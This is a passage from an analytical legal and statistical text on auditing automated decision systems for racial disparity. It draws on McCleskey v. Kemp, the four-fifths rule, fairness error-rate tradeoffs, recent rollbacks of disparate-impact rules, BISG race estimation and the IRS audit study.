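In 1978, a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and the court sentenced him to death. He challenged the sentence with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, who had examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. They found these rates of death sentences:

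| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Some murders are worse than others, so Baldus also adjusted for other facts about each case. In a model with 39 nonracial variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for killing a white person as for killing a Black person. The defendant's race made much less difference, with an odds ratio of 1.1. The disparity was clearest in cases of middling severity, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In those cases, 34.4% of defendants with white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims.

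Years after the trial, the federal district judge who heard this challenge rejected the study, partly because some data were missing. He also complained that its largest model, which had an r² just under 0.5, failed to predict the outcome "in half of the cases." He misunderstood r², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, not how many cases it predicts correctly.

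In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed the study was statistically valid but still ruled against McCleskey, again by five votes to four. Powell, now writing for the majority, reasoned that such a study could show only a risk that race had influenced some death sentences, and a smaller risk that it had influenced any particular one. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* recounts that Powell later said this was the case in which he most wished he had voted differently.

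### Why Partida won and McCleskey lost

The size of the disparity does not explain the different results. Powell distinguished McCleskey's evidence from the statistics in jury-selection cases on four grounds:

- Jury-selection statistics describe the work of one commission. Georgia's combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each with different members, and of prosecutors whom voters in different counties had elected.
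- Jury commissioners apply a short list of legal qualifications, while a jury in a death penalty case may consider anything relevant about the crime and the defendant's life.
- A state can ask its commissioners to explain their choices. It generally cannot question jurors about their verdicts, and Powell thought prosecutors should not have to defend decisions made years earlier.
- Criminal justice depends on discretion, so the Court would demand "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

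The third ground is uncomfortable because it let the state benefit from the difficulty of questioning its decision-makers. Blackmun dissented because he thought McCleskey, like Partida, had shown enough to require an explanation from the state.

### One model instead of many juries

An automated system looks much more like the Texas commission than the Georgia juries. Powell wrote that a commission's or employer's decisions over time are "fairly attributable" to it, so an unexplained disparity can indicate "a consistent policy of the decisionmaker." The benefits agency's scoring formula applies the same weights to the same list of inputs for all 10,000 applicants. The agency can also inspect the formula, rerun it and explain its results, which Georgia could not do with its juries. These facts suggest that Powell's first three grounds are weak objections to statistics about a single model.

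But a consistent policy need not have a discriminatory purpose. The Texas commissioners chose each name themselves, whereas the agency's model may flag more of group B even though no one wanted that result. The agency would also find the gap easier to explain than Texas did. Under *Castaneda*, a state can rebut a prima facie case by showing that racially neutral criteria and procedures produced the disparity, and the agency could try to do this by listing the model's inputs and showing how much each contributes to the gap.

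Courts may also require a larger gap outside jury selection. Powell wrote that statistics must normally show a "stark" pattern to prove purpose on their own. His examples included *Yick Wo* and *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), in which Alabama redrew a city's boundaries to remove 395 of its 400 Black voters and no white ones. The Court has accepted smaller disparities in jury selection, including ratios of about 2 to 1 in *Castaneda* and 1.6 to 1 in an earlier Georgia case, because of the nature of that task. The agency's ratio of 2 to 1 might therefore be enough for a list of grand jurors but not for a benefits office, unless the challenger had other evidence.

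The comparison with the Texas commission also weakens if people make the final decision. Suppose the model flags applicants but 60 caseworkers choose whom to investigate. A racial gap in investigations would then reflect the decisions of 60 people, and the agency could argue that *McCleskey* applies. The auditor should measure the gap in flags separately from the gap in investigations, and report the results for each version of the model.

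### How unlikely is the gap, and how large is it?

The auditor can test the agency's gap much as the Court tested the one in Hidalgo County. The model flagged 600 of 10,000 applicants, or 6%. If group membership made no difference, random variation in the gap would have this standard deviation:

√(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.00594

The actual gap is 0.05, so:

z = 0.05 / 0.00594 ≈ 8.4

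A gap of 8.4 standard deviations is far beyond "two or three," so chance is not a plausible explanation. But z also depends on the number of applicants, so it does not measure how large the gap between the rates is. The next table shows a small agency with the same 5% and 10% rates and a huge agency with a much smaller gap.

| Applicants | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | z | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
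| 500 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 8.4 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 of 800,000 (5%) | 10,400 of 200,000 (5.2%) | 3.7 | 1.04 |

The smallest agency's gap is as large as the one in the running example, but it could plausibly be due to chance. The largest agency's gap is too small to be good evidence that anyone was trying to burden group B, even though it is almost certainly not due to chance.

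Auditors should therefore report both rates and the difference between them, with a confidence interval for that difference. In the running example, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 6.4. For the agency with 500 applicants, the interval is about −1.3 to 11.3, so the data are compatible with either no gap or a very serious one.

Courts have also had to deal with small samples. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner wanted the Fourth Circuit to consider one year of grand jury figures by itself. The court found that sample too small to provide "even a marginal inference of discrimination" and looked at seven years instead. An auditor can similarly combine several months of decisions, provided that the model did not change during that period.

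The problem gets worse when auditors examine smaller groups, such as women over 60 in group B. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to each group's size and identify the smallest disparity the data could reveal. This prevents an agency from presenting "we found no significant gap" as good news when it had too few cases to find one.

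Ruling out chance does not establish what caused the gap. Baldus tried to find the cause by comparing murders that were alike in other respects, and an auditor can similarly compare applicants whose reported income differs from their tax records by the same amount. The choice of what to adjust for can determine the result. If the auditor adjusts for postcode, the gap may disappear, but only because the auditor has assumed that flagging people for their postcode is legitimate. An audit should show the gap before and after each adjustment and give the reason for the adjustment.

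### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the size of a gap comes from employment law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. The police test in *Davis* would have failed that standard by a wide margin, since about 43% of Black applicants passed compared with 87% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.49.

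The four-fifths rule is quick to apply, but it ignores sample size. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67. The employer fails, though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that hires 60% of 10,000 men and 50% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.83, though the gap is 14 standard deviations.

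The answer can also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. In the benefits example, the good outcome is avoiding a flag, which 95% of group A and 90% of group B do. The ratio is 0.95, so the model passes the four-fifths rule, and it would still pass if group B's flag rate rose to 24%. But members of group B are twice as likely to be flagged. Comparing flag rates describes the burden better, because the harm falls on the people who are flagged. For any rare penalty, the four-fifths rule will miss very large differences if the auditor applies it to the rates at which people escape the penalty.

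The four-fifths rule has never been a constitutional test. Chien and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, called it "merely a rule of thumb," and that machine learning researchers have given it too much weight. They also write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but the Court decided that case seven years before the guidelines containing the rule were issued.

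The four-fifths rule may also soon lose its official status. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, which appear to be the ones containing the rule. Withdrawal would not change the text of Title VII, and the ratio would remain a convenient first check.

### Equal accuracy but unequal errors

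Flag rates do not show whether the model was right. Suppose an auditor somehow learns which applications were fraudulent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent | 320 (4%) | 160 (8%) |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Honest but flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent but missed | 120 | 60 |
| Precision: share of flags that were correct | 50% | 50% |
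| Recall: share of fraud that the model caught | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| False-positive rate: share of honest applicants flagged | 2.6% | 5.4% |

The agency can truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups and that it catches the same share of fraud in each, even though the model is about twice as likely to flag an honest applicant in group B as an honest applicant in group A.

Both are right because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applications that are actually fraudulent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017. If b is the base rate, then:

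false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Precision and recall are the same for both groups, so only the first term differs. It is 0.04/0.96, or 0.042, for group A and 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, for group B. When base rates differ, a model can't have equal precision, equal recall and equal false-positive rates unless it catches no fraud or never flags an honest person.

Suppose the agency wants honest people in group B to face the same 2.6% risk of being wrongly flagged as those in group A, while still catching 100 of group B's 160 frauds. It could then wrongly flag 48 people in group B instead of 100. Precision in group B would rise to 68%, so a flag there would be stronger evidence of fraud than a flag in group A. The agency would need a model that is better at recognizing fraud in group B. To equalize the risk with its present model, it would have to miss more fraud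 in group B or flag more honest people in group A.

Equal flag rates would also conflict with equal detection rates. If the agency flagged 5% of group B and half of those flags were correct, it would catch 50 of the 160 frauds, or 31%, compared with 62.5% in group A.

This conflict led to a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organization, reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. The tool's developer answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both races.

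### Hellman's case for looking at errors

The law professor Deborah Hellman sided partly with the critics in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argued that equal precision concerns what officials should believe. If half the flags in each group are correct, a caseworker should be equally suspicious of every flagged applicant. But fairness usually concerns what officials do to people, and an official can act unfairly on an accurate belief.

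Hellman therefore recommended comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. This ratio reflects how a system balances harm to innocent people against the harm of missing guilty ones. If a system wrongly flags five people in one group for every fraud it misses, but only one person in another group, its designers may have cared less about innocent people in the first group. Hellman considered unequal ratios a reason to suspect unfairness, not unfair in themselves.

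By this measure, the benefits model raises no suspicion. It wrongly flags 200 people and misses 120 frauds in group A, and it wrongly flags 100 people and misses 60 frauds in group B, so the ratio of false positives to false negatives is about 1.7 in both groups. Yet the false-positive rates differ greatly. Someone who accepts Hellman's point about action could reasonably prefer the false-positive rate, because it measures an honest applicant's risk of being wrongly flagged.

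*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues, 2023) makes the main reply, which is that these error measures depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose an agency has perfectly calibrated risk scores and investigates everyone above 30%, whatever their group. If more members of group B have scores just above 30%, more honest people in B will face investigation. Hellman's preferred ratio can differ between groups for the same reason. To equalize the errors, the agency might have to use different cutoffs for applicants with identical risks, and setting cutoffs by race is an explicit racial classification.

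This is a good reason not to require equal error rates, but a weaker objection to Hellman's more modest proposal to treat unequal errors as a reason to investigate. The investigation might find that the model has poor data on group B, and the agency could improve that data without using different cutoffs. The reply also assumes that the risk scores are accurate, which the agency cannot establish from flagged cases alone.

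### Looking for the fraud that the model missed

An agency normally investigates only the applications it flags. It would know that 200 of the 400 flags in group A were correct, but not that the model had missed 120 other frauds.

The number of frauds the model missed, which the agency's ordinary records don't include, can change the interpretation. Suppose the model had missed 440 frauds in group A instead of 120. The records would look the same, and precision would still be 50% in both groups, but the base rate would then be 8% in both. The model would be catching only 31% of fraud in group A and 62.5% in group B, so the agency would be pursuing group B more aggressively even though people in both groups committed fraud equally often.

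To tell these possibilities apart, the agency has to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications. The investigators should not know which applications the model flagged or, ideally, which group each applicant belongs to. The sample has to be large. If group A's unflagged applications contain 120 frauds, a sample of 500 will include about eight. From eight cases, the agency could only estimate that the unflagged applications contain between about 60 and 240 frauds, and that recall is between 46% and 76%.

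However, the auditor can estimate the false-positive rate quite well without the sample, because honest applicants vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. In group A, the rate is about 2.6% whether the model missed no frauds or 240. The false-positive rate is therefore a practical measure of the burden on honest people, but it cannot show whether a difference in fraud explains the gap in flags.

If the sample confirms that fraud is twice as common in group B, the agency has the kind of explanation that Texas failed to provide. Fraud rates of 4% and 8%, with the same precision and recall in both groups, produce exactly the flag rates of 5% and 10%. This explanation would be strong evidence against discriminatory purpose, but it would not excuse a model that used race to reach those results.

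### Where disparate impact stands in late 2026

A challenger who cannot prove discriminatory purpose needs a statute that forbids unjustified disparities, and the federal government has been narrowing that option. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). An executive order can direct agencies to change their regulations and stop bringing cases, although it cannot repeal a statute.

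The change matters most for programs that receive federal money, because disparate-impact liability under Title VI came from each agency's regulations. The Justice Department removed this liability from its regulations in a December 2025 final rule, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development has endorsed. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

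The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has now done the same, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that HHS removed a ban on methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, color or national origin. The ban would have fitted the fraud model closely if the agency ran an HHS-funded program such as Medicaid. Applicants already could not sue under the ban themselves, but HHS could have used it to investigate the agency and no longer can.

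Supporters of these changes argue that people who rely on disparate impact mistake differences in behavior for discrimination. O'Neil (2026), in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, objects to earlier guidance that treated unequal rates of school discipline as evidence of discrimination even if some students had caused more trouble. This objection, which resembles the point about base rates, is not decisive because a gap alone does not establish liability. A defendant can still win by justifying the practice, so an agency with good evidence that fraud rates differ between groups could offer that evidence in its defense.

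Credit rules have changed too. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and said the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21 and replaced language from 1977. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such liability in August. Borrowers can still ask a court to read the act differently, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will agree with the CFPB.

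Housing claims have firmer support, because the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide these claims without HUD's three-step test. Kelly (2026) advises housing providers in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects whatever HUD does. Employment claims are also secure unless Congress changes the law, because it wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

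Several states still allow disparate-impact claims or have extended them. Lenders still face disparate-impact liability in California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, according to Leung (2026). An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers. Colorado's 2024 AI law instead imposed a duty of reasonable care.

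State consumer protection laws might provide another way to challenge a private lender. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the federal standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A court applying this standard weighs the harm directly against the benefits, whereas in a disparate-impact claim it considers whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender's interest. It is still uncertain how courts would apply the unfairness standard to discrimination, and seven states exempt most lenders from their laws.

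The borrower the bank rejected may therefore have a stronger claim in one state than in another. Applicants to the benefits agency would need a state civil rights law that covers public services and allows disparate-impact claims.

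## How can an audit measure groups that nobody has declared?

The calculations so far have assumed that the benefits agency knows which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. Many agencies and companies have no records of group membership. Courts have seldom faced this problem. The Washington police knew the race of the people who took Test 21, and nobody doubted that most Massachusetts veterans were men.

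*Castaneda* is a partial exception, because the Court identified Mexican American grand jurors by their Spanish surnames. The method is crude, since some Mexican Americans have other surnames and some people with Spanish surnames are not Mexican American. It was good enough in Hidalgo County because no plausible error could explain such a large shortfall of Mexican American jurors. An auditor comparing flag rates of 5% and 10% has much less room for error.

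### Why the records are missing

The law limits how some businesses can collect data on race. As Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, American lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race in credit cards and car loans, yet they may ask applicants their race only to check their own compliance, and answering must be voluntary. Mortgage lenders, however, do record applicants' race. Health plans often lack this information because it is expensive to collect and patients fear that someone will use it against them.

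Missing records can also make it hard to help people after a case ends. Chien and colleagues describe a 2007 settlement with policyholders who had alleged racial discrimination in Allstate's insurance prices. Allstate had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have had a claim.

### Asking, linking and estimating

The simplest solution is to ask people to identify their own group, so that the auditor does not have to guess. But some will leave the question blank, and those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to. The benefits agency should ask everyone before it decides, on a form that caseworkers and the model never see. If it asked afterwards, applicants under investigation might be less willing to answer, which would distort the comparison.

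The agency could also link its files to records that already include race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in part of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, their study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They matched taxpayers by name and address to the voter rolls of North Carolina. The state required registrants to state their race until 1993 and has since made it optional. The unique match rate was 47%, which gave about 2.5 million records. Registered voters in one state are not a random sample of taxpayers, so the researchers used these records to check their method rather than to replace it.

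An audit can estimate race from names and addresses, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case over car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department specifies a privacy-enhanced version for measuring who sees housing advertisements on its platforms.

### How BISG works

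BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, which the census publishes for common surnames. It then adjusts that share for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The last term is the fraction of all the group's members who live in the area. Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A, and that the applicant's area is home to 0.0004 of all B and 0.0001 of all A:

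B: 0.30 × 0.0004 = 0.00012

A: 0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00007

P(B) = 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00007) ≈ 0.63

Based on the surname alone, the person is more likely to belong to group A. But members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in this area, so B is more likely once the estimate includes location.

Elzayn and colleagues also used first names, which are more informative than surnames for identifying Black Americans. If the applicant's first name is three times as common in B as in A, B's figure rises to 0.00036 and the probability to about 0.84.

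These calculations assume that, within a group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. This is often wrong. A single census category can include people of several national origins, who have different surnames and settled in different towns. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption probably fails in practice, but their estimates were still fairly well calibrated. When estimates are well calibrated, about 63% of the people given a 63% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. Calibration was worse for taxpayers who claimed a credit for low-income workers, among whom the method seemed to underestimate the probability of being Black.

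The benefits agency could have the same problem. Census figures describe everyone who lives in an area, while the agency sees only those who apply for benefits. If group B is poorer than its neighbors, it will make up a larger share of applicants than of residents, and the estimates will be too low.

### Turning probabilities into a gap

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce the wrong gap. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the auditor uses addresses alone and the agency serves two areas:

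| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants in group B | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share in group B | 6.7% | 60% |
| Flagged | 300 (4%) | 300 (12%) |

Suppose also that within each area, the model flags both groups at the same rate. It then flags 280 + 120 = 400 people in group A (5%) and 20 + 180 = 200 in group B (10%), as in the running example. The auditor knows only the share of each group and the number of flags in each area.

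An auditor can assign everyone to their most likely group. Everyone in Area 1 is then counted as A, with a flag rate of 4%, and everyone in Area 2 as B, with a rate of 12%. The measured gap is 8 points instead of 5. It is too large because the auditor has counted 500 members of B from Area 1, which has fewer flags, as A, and 1,000 members of A from Area 2, which has more flags, as B.

An audit can instead use the probabilities as weights. Each applicant in Area 2 counts as 0.6 of a person in B and 0.4 of a person in A. The estimates are then 10% for B and 5% for A, which are exactly right.

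The weighted estimates are right only because the model treats neighbors alike. Suppose instead that 40 of the 300 people it flags in Area 1 belong to B, and 210 of the 300 in Area 2. The true rates are now 4.4% for A and 12.5% for B, a gap of 8.1 points. But the number of flags in each area has not changed, so the weighted estimate of the gap is still 5 points. It leaves out the difference in treatment between neighbors, which is the part of the gap that looks most like discrimination.

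Chen and colleagues compared estimated gaps in loan approval with the true gaps in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' race. Assigning people to a group exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them.

A stricter threshold made the exaggeration worse. When the researchers classified only people with a probability above 90%, they left out 63% of applicants, compared with 6.5% at a threshold of 50%. The people who remained lived mostly in highly segregated areas, which differ from other areas in income as well as race.

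Either error can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Weighting understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbors and overstates it if the group does better. An auditor should therefore report both estimates and explain whether each is likely to be too high or too low.

The agency might instead use a language model to guess each applicant's group from their letter. This could be more accurate than using an address, but if the guessing model and the fraud model react to the same phrases, the wrong guesses will be concentrated among flagged applicants and the measured gap will be misleading.

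### When the data fit many different gaps

The two versions of the example have true gaps of 5 and 8.1 points, yet they look identical to the auditor. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this problem is general. The auditor has one dataset that links names and addresses to decisions, and another that links them to groups. Neither includes both the decision and the group, so many different gaps will fit both datasets except under unrealistically strong conditions.

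An auditor can calculate the full range of gaps between the groups' flag rates that fit the data. In the example, all 600 flagged people could belong to B, which would give rates of 30% for B and zero for A. They could also all belong to A, which would give 7.5% for A and zero for B. Without further assumptions, the auditor can't tell which group the model flags more often.

The range shrinks if names and addresses predict the group more accurately, or if the auditor assumes something about how the model behaves. For example, if the auditor assumes that the model flags B at least as often as A in each area, the weighted estimate of 5 points becomes the smallest possible gap.

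Comparing areas gives an upper limit. As group B's share of applicants rises from 6.7% to 60%, the flag rate rises from 4% to 12%. A straight line through those two points predicts a flag rate of 3% in an area with nobody from B and 18% in an area with nobody from A, a gap of 15 points. This estimate attributes the whole difference between the areas to group membership, so it is too high if members of each group are also flagged more often when they live in Area 2. If both assumptions hold, the true gap is between 5 and 15 points.

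*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) describes another method and applies it to tax deductions for mortgage interest. The method assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. That may be reasonable for a tax deduction, but it would be a poor assumption for a fraud model that takes applicants' names as input, especially if a paired test had shown that the names affect its decisions.

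### Who gets a tax audit?

Elzayn and colleagues used this pair of limits to study IRS tax audits. The IRS does not record race or use it to choose whom to audit. Outsiders had long suspected a racial disparity but could not see the confidential files. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, that changed after President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies in 2021 to assess the racial effects of their programs, and Treasury economists began working with Stanford researchers.

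The team examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The estimated difference in audit rates was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audited only 0.54% of all returns.

Kallus and colleagues' method gave a range too wide to show which group faced more audits, so the result depends on the added assumptions. Matched North Carolina records supported those assumptions. Black taxpayers faced more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, so the weighted estimate was too low. Audit rates also rose with that probability within each racial group, so the straight-line estimate was too high. These records cover only one state, and the patterns may not hold everywhere, but the IRS later reached similar conclusions in its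 own work.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. These audits showed how much tax people owed, including people the usual system would not have chosen.

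They then simulated different ways of choosing returns to audit. A model built to find people who had overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others. One built to find the most unpaid tax from any source selected them less often, because the largest sums usually came from people who had hidden business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. The disparity therefore depended heavily on what the IRS had decided to look for.

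Missing data may have contributed too. Federal records more often lacked the father's Social Security number for children of Black and Hispanic men, which made it harder to confirm that those children qualified for the credit. The IRS told inspectors that this had probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

### What the IRS did next

In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) said its internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. The next year it introduced a new scoring model and began developing two machine-learning alternatives. It also cut new EITC audits by 53%, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspectors (TIGTA).

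Fewer EITC audits will shrink the overall gap in audit rates because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But if the IRS selects claimants as before, Black claimants will still face audits several times as often as others. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, although the agency planned to check the new system by estimating taxpayers' race from their names and addresses. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selects every year.

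That work had already lost some support inside the government in January 2025, when the Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the president's order against DEI programs had probably stalled efforts to fix the disparity.

### Whose idea of a person's race counts?

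BISG estimates the race or ethnicity that whoever filled in a household's census form would report for each person. Someone who discriminates may be acting on a different belief. In *Estate of Amos v. City of Page* (2001), a federal appeals court let an equal protection claim proceed on the allegation that police had made less effort to find a missing white man because they thought he was Native American. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about free speech in *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), after a city demoted a police officer because it wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor.

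These decisions suggest that a claim of worse treatment because of race depends on perceived identity. Trial courts have disagreed about whether Title VII works the same way. Actual membership matters more for claims that a neutral rule burdens a group.

The two measures can give different answers. Suppose the benefits agency's model flags a man in group A because his surname is common in group B. An audit based on how people describe themselves will count him as a flagged member of group A, which makes the gap between the groups look smaller. A paired test would detect that his surname, a signal of race, affected how he was treated.

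Applying this reasoning to a model's own inferences is a further step. If the agency fed each applicant's estimated probability of belonging to B into its fraud model, errors in the estimates would be a poor defense, because the agency would still be sorting people by race, even if inaccurately. The idea of perceived identity is harder to apply to a language model that reacts to a word in a letter, because an auditor can show that the word changed the decision but not that the model inferred the applicant was a member of B.

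### Is it legal to collect or estimate race?

Courts have generally said that a government agency does not trigger strict scrutiny merely by recording applicants' race. The census case that Yang and Dobbie cite began in 2000, when five people objected to the questions on race and ethnicity, which they had to answer by law or face a fine. One of them, Edgar Morales, was born in Mexico but called himself American rather than Hispanic.

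In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), Judge Melinda Harmon ruled against the plaintiffs, distinguishing between collecting racial data and using it to govern. She also relied on a 1976 decision that required New Hampshire to report its employees' race to the federal government. That court said such figures are often useful for deciding whether illegal discrimination has occurred, and that a hypothetical risk of misuse was not a reason to ban them.

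In *Morales v. Evans* (2001), the Fifth Circuit affirmed Harmon's decision, but its short opinion has little value as precedent. The National Health Law Program (2023), an advocacy group, also supports the distinction, arguing that the Equal Protection Clause governs only the misuse of demographic data.

The main objection to self-classification is that people do not really classify themselves, because the government writes the list of boxes. Bhatnagar (2022), in *Identifying the Identified*, calls self-classification a "myth." The objection applies more strongly to estimating people's groups, since a surname method would probably label Morales Hispanic without asking him, although he rejected that label in court.

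*Morales* did not concern estimated race, so applying it here is an inference. The agency's position would be strongest if the estimates had no effect on how it treated anyone. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the names and addresses, gave the other researchers only anonymized results, and matched the voter records in a separate, restricted environment. The benefits agency could similarly keep individual estimates away from caseworkers and the fraud model, and publish only group totals.

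A state could still forbid such measurement. *Unequal Protection* (2005) examines a California proposal that would have stopped public bodies from collecting much of their data on race. A university, for example, might not have known how many Black students it had. California's voters rejected the proposal in 2003.

### Small, mixed and overlapping groups

Every estimate also depends on how the auditor defines the groups, and a different definition could have changed the gap that the tax study found. The study treated multiracial people and anyone who reported Hispanic ethnicity as non-Black, because its name lists did. For married couples filing jointly, it estimated the race of only one spouse.

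Small groups can disappear from the audit. Suppose 300 of the agency's applicants belong to group C, but name and address never indicate more than a 40% chance that someone belongs to it. If every applicant is more likely to be in A or B, assigning each to the most likely group will leave C empty. Weighting keeps group C in the audit, but its estimated flag rate will come largely from people who are not members. The agency would do better to ask applicants which group they belong to, or to work with an organization that serves the group.

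An audit can also miss a disparity that affects people who belong to two protected classes. Suppose half the applicants are women, one-fifth of each sex belongs to group B, and the model flags 10% of women in B but only 5% of everyone else. The audit would find a rate of 7.5% for B against 5% for everyone outside it, and 6% for women against 5% for men. Neither comparison shows that the model flags women in B at twice the rate of everyone else.

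Courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can combine protected traits in one claim. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal trial judge refused to let Black women combine race and sex. Four years later, in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, an appeals court held that Title VII protects Black women even if the employer treats Black men and white women fairly. An auditor should check combined groups as well as separate ones, provided each has enough people.

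### Groups that only the model recognizes

A model may also single out people who share no protected trait. It might flag applicants who recently moved, apply late at night and use an old phone. Other people don't think of these applicants as a group, and the applicants probably don't either.

The Supreme Court has left some room for new protected groups. In *Hernandez v. Texas* (1954), which concerned the exclusion of Mexican Americans from juries, the Court said that community prejudices change and that other groups may come to need protection. It also said that whether a distinct group exists in a community "is a question of fact" (reprinted by Oregon State University). But that question is about how a community treats people, so a pattern in a model's data that nobody in the community has noticed would not easily qualify as a distinct group.

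The auditor should first find out who is in the cluster. If 70% of the late-night applicants with old phones belong to group B, compared with 20% of all applicants, the cluster may be a proxy for race. If its members resemble other applicants in race and sex, rational-basis review will almost certainly apply, even if they could never have guessed what they had in common.

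## Whose intent counts when a model makes the decision?

The benefits agency's auditor may now have good evidence that the model flags group B twice as often as group A, and that chance does not explain the gap. Unless the model sorts applicants by race, a constitutional challenge also needs proof that somebody wanted group B to bear the burden. Officials seldom put such a motive in writing, so courts accept circumstantial evidence of it. Courts developed the rules for that evidence in cases where every decision-maker was human.

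### A refusal to rezone

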